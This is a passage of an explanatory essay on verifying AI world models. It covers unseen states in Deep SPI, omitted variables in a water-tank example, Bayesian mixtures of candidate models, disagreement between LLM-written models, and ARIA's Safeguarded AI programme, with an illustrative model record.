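A world model's average error covers only situations that occurred during data collection. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example in which a system almost never takes a certain action. The action leads to a region where every reward is negative, but the data include so little of this region that the model predicts a reward of 20 there. This mistake hardly affects the average error, but a planner that uses the model will choose the action every time.

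They solve this by letting the system's behaviour change only slightly before it collects new data. Under the theorem, a new plan can make any action more likely by a factor of less than 1/γ. With γ = 0.99, that is an increase of about 1%, so an action with a probability of 10% could rise to about 10.1%. Any action that the old plan never took must stay unused. Under those conditions, the errors measured with the old plan limit the errors with the new one. The program they tested on video games uses a looser rule because the strict one is hard to enforce.

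Delgrange's 2026 paper considers a warehouse robot trained mainly in one corridor. The robot discovers a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but forklifts use the shortcut at times when the robot has never been there. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark such a route as uncertified and update its estimate of the model's error as the robot collects data. The proposal is a research agenda, and Delgrange acknowledges that current estimates usually assume a fixed set of data or a fully explored environment.

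The error also covers only the quantities that somebody recorded. More varied tests of the tank would expose a return pipe missing from the model, because the returning water changes the level. But suppose the drain empties into a neighbour's cellar. A model that omits the cellar might still predict the water level perfectly in every situation, and its measured error would be 0 because neither the observations nor the rewards include the cellar.

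### Changing the variables to test the choice

A small measured error doesn't show that a model has the right variables. Reviewers can test the modelling choices directly, for example by adding a variable or relaxing a restriction and checking whether the guarantee still holds. The table shows this test applied separately to five features of the original tank, which starts at 8 or below.

| Change to the tank model | Highest possible level | Does the tank overflow? |
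|---|---|---|
| The level can be a fraction | Just under 9 | No |
| All the inflow can arrive before the drain removes anything | 9 | No |
| The gauge can be wrong by up to 0.2 units | 9 | No |
| The drain can jam for one step, then works for at least one | 9 | No |
| The drain can jam for two steps, then works for at least one | 11 | Yes |

In the first row, a level of 7.9 is too low to open the drain, so the water can rise to 8.9 before the drain opens and lowers it. In the last row, the level can go from 8 to 9, 10, 9, 10 and then 11. The original promise that the level never exceeds 8 fails in every row, but the tank overflows only in the last one.

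These results show engineers where they need evidence. Using whole-number levels is a harmless simplification if nothing else changes, but how long a jam lasts matters a great deal. An engineer who asked only whether the drain could jam would have missed that difference.

With a learned model, a reviewer can't simply add a variable, but can check whether the encoder has merged states that need different actions. *Deep SPI* gives an example of this too. A system reaches one state 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and its encoder treats them as the same. A certain action earns 2 in the common state and loses 20 in the rare one. Since the system can't tell them apart, it has to act in the same way in both, and the action gives an average of

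0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2

If the encoder separated the two states, the system could take the action only in the state where it is safe. In a small maze built on this pattern, a standard learning method merged the two critical positions and scored about 4.8. Delgrange and colleagues' method learned to separate them and scored about 8.

Reviewers can also compare models with different variables. For example, one engineer might model the tank's level while another models all the water in the tank and its pipes. With the supply always at 1 unit per step, the first model predicts that the level will eventually alternate between 7 and 8. The second predicts that the total will rise by 1 at every step. Both predictions can be true only if the drained water leaves the system somewhere, so the engineers have to find out where it goes.

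Developers can make this comparison easily by asking several language models for a world model of the same situation. Djaffal and colleagues describe a robot setting out chairs for a company dinner in Riyadh. The host has asked for mixed seating, but a staff member says privately that the venue prefers to separate men and women. The language model Qwen wrote a world model with five possible final outcomes, and GPT wrote one with two. A reviewer could ask which outcomes GPT had left out or combined, and whether the difference affects the guarantee.

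The same language model may also give different answers to the same request. Djaffal and colleagues sent each language model the same request three times for each game. All three results matched the reference in only 4 of 45 cases.

Disagreement between two models is more informative than agreement, since models that agree may have left out the same thing. When they differ, at least one choice needs an explanation, though both may be reasonable.

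### What if people keep several models?

People can keep several models instead of choosing one, and give each a probability. This is called a *Bayesian mixture*. After each observation, they multiply each model's probability by the observation's probability under that model, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

Suppose that there are three candidate models of the tank's drain, and that it then opens 50 times in summer without jamming:

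| Candidate | Probability before | Probability after 50 openings |
|---|---|---|
| The drain always works | 89% | 98.8% |
| It jams on 10% of openings | 10% | 0.06% |
| It always jams in frost and never otherwise | 1% | 1.1% |

The observations almost eliminate the second candidate, because it had only about a 0.5% chance of producing 50 good openings in a row. They don't count against the third, because there was no frost. On the first frosty day, the mixture therefore gives about a 1.1% chance of a jam.

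A cautious planner can go further and refuse any action that is dangerous under any reasonably likely candidate. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues developed such a rule in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Delgrange describes a related method that accepts a new plan only if it is an improvement under every model consistent with the data. In the tank example, a planner that considers every candidate that is at least 1% likely would not rely on the drain in frost.

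But such guarantees require one of the candidate models to be true, or close enough to the truth to predict the danger. If nobody had included the frost model, the mixture would put the chance of a jam on the frosty day at about 0.006%. More summer data would push that estimate even lower.

Including every possible computer program as a candidate model wouldn't remove the need for choices. Nobody can calculate with that many programs, and even in theory somebody has to choose what data they receive. If they receive only the water level, no program can use temperature readings or predict water in the cellar. A mixture of models is still better than a single model because it keeps alternatives that the data haven't tested. Reviewers can inspect its list of candidates too, and they should ask which ones are missing.

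### The Safeguarded AI programme

Reviewers also need somewhere to keep these models and the proofs that depend on them. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build this in a programme directed by David Dalrymple. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) is the programme's original thesis.

ARIA's plan in *Safeguarded AI* included a shared language and platform on which people could "maintain formal world models and specifications, and check proof certificates". The language was to represent different kinds of uncertainty and support over-approximation in many fields. Advanced AI would also help experts in each field build mathematical models, and a "gatekeeper" AI would use such models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI systems.

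A shared language would make models easier to inspect because an expert on power grids could read and dispute one without learning a new notation each time. Having the platform keep every version of a model, with the reasons for each change, would help even more. A reviewer could then see when someone removed a variable and which proofs had relied on the earlier version.

In late 2025, shortly before applications closed, the programme stopped choosing a team for the second phase of its machine-learning work. In an interview published that November, ARIA (2025) explained that AI was improving so quickly that the programme expected many of the abilities it had planned to fund to be developed without its funding.

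ARIA updated the thesis in May 2026 to expand the work on tools and apply them to cybersecurity. *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes the planned tools as an open-source kit that "fleets of AI agents" would use to produce formally verified work. A later call for proposals invited blue teams to build and verify security-critical components and a red team to attack them. ARIA had not yet announced the winners.

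Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because software is easier to model than a power grid or a clinical trial. But the new plan relies more on AI agents and less on human experts than the original. If agents write the world models as well as the proofs, ARIA will face the problem that Djaffal and colleagues measured, in which a model passes every mechanical check and still describes a different situation.

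### An example of a record

A reviewer of the tank would want a short document listing each modelling choice and the evidence for it. The record below is an illustration, and all its evidence is invented.

It describes the second version of the model. The first version used whole-number levels, a perfect gauge and a drain that opened at 8. Fractions, gauge errors and early inflow were each harmless when tested separately, but together they can make the tank overflow:

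1. The level is 8.1, but the gauge shows 7.9, so the drain stays shut. One unit flows in and raises the level to 9.1.
2. The drain opens at the next step, but the next unit of water arrives before the drain has removed anything. The level reaches 10.1 and water spills.

The engineers therefore changed the controller to open the drain at a reading of 7. The drain can now stay shut only if the true level is below 7.2. The level can then reach almost 8.2 by the end of that step, and almost 9.2 during the next one.

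**Tank model, version 2 (illustration)**

*Guarantee: if the tank starts below 8.2, the level always stays below 9.2. The rim is at 10.*

| Type of choice | What the model assumes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | The level is the height of the water at the wall gauge | Staff compared the gauge with a measuring stick at eleven heights, and the largest error was 0.2 |
| Variable left out | Water in the drain pipe never returns to the tank | Staff put dye in the drain, and none appeared at the inlet |
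| Range | The level can be any number from 0 to 10, including fractions | Staff measured the height of the rim |
| Range | Between 0 and 1 unit flows in during each step, counting all the water that enters | The pipe can't carry more at the highest supply pressure |
| Rule | An open drain removes 2 units per step at any level from 7 to 10 | Staff timed it at four levels |
| Time | The controller reads the gauge once per step, and the inflow may arrive before the drain acts | None needed for the inflow, because this is the worst case; the controller's log confirms the readings |
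| Excluded cause | The drain doesn't jam for more than one step while the supply is on | An alarm shuts off the supply after one step without the expected fall; staff test it monthly |
| Excluded cause | The drain and the supply valve don't jam together | Both worked in every test above 5 °C; nobody has tested them in colder weather, so the guarantee doesn't apply there |
| Excluded cause | Nobody pours water into the tank | The lid has a lock, but nobody records whether it is closed |
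| Excluded cause | Sloshing doesn't raise the water at one end | None |

The last two rows need attention first. The tank has only 0.8 units to spare at its fullest, so a 1-unit bucket or a wave 1 unit high could make it overflow. The engineers could add a sensor to the lid and a second gauge at the far end of the tank, then record the results in version 3.
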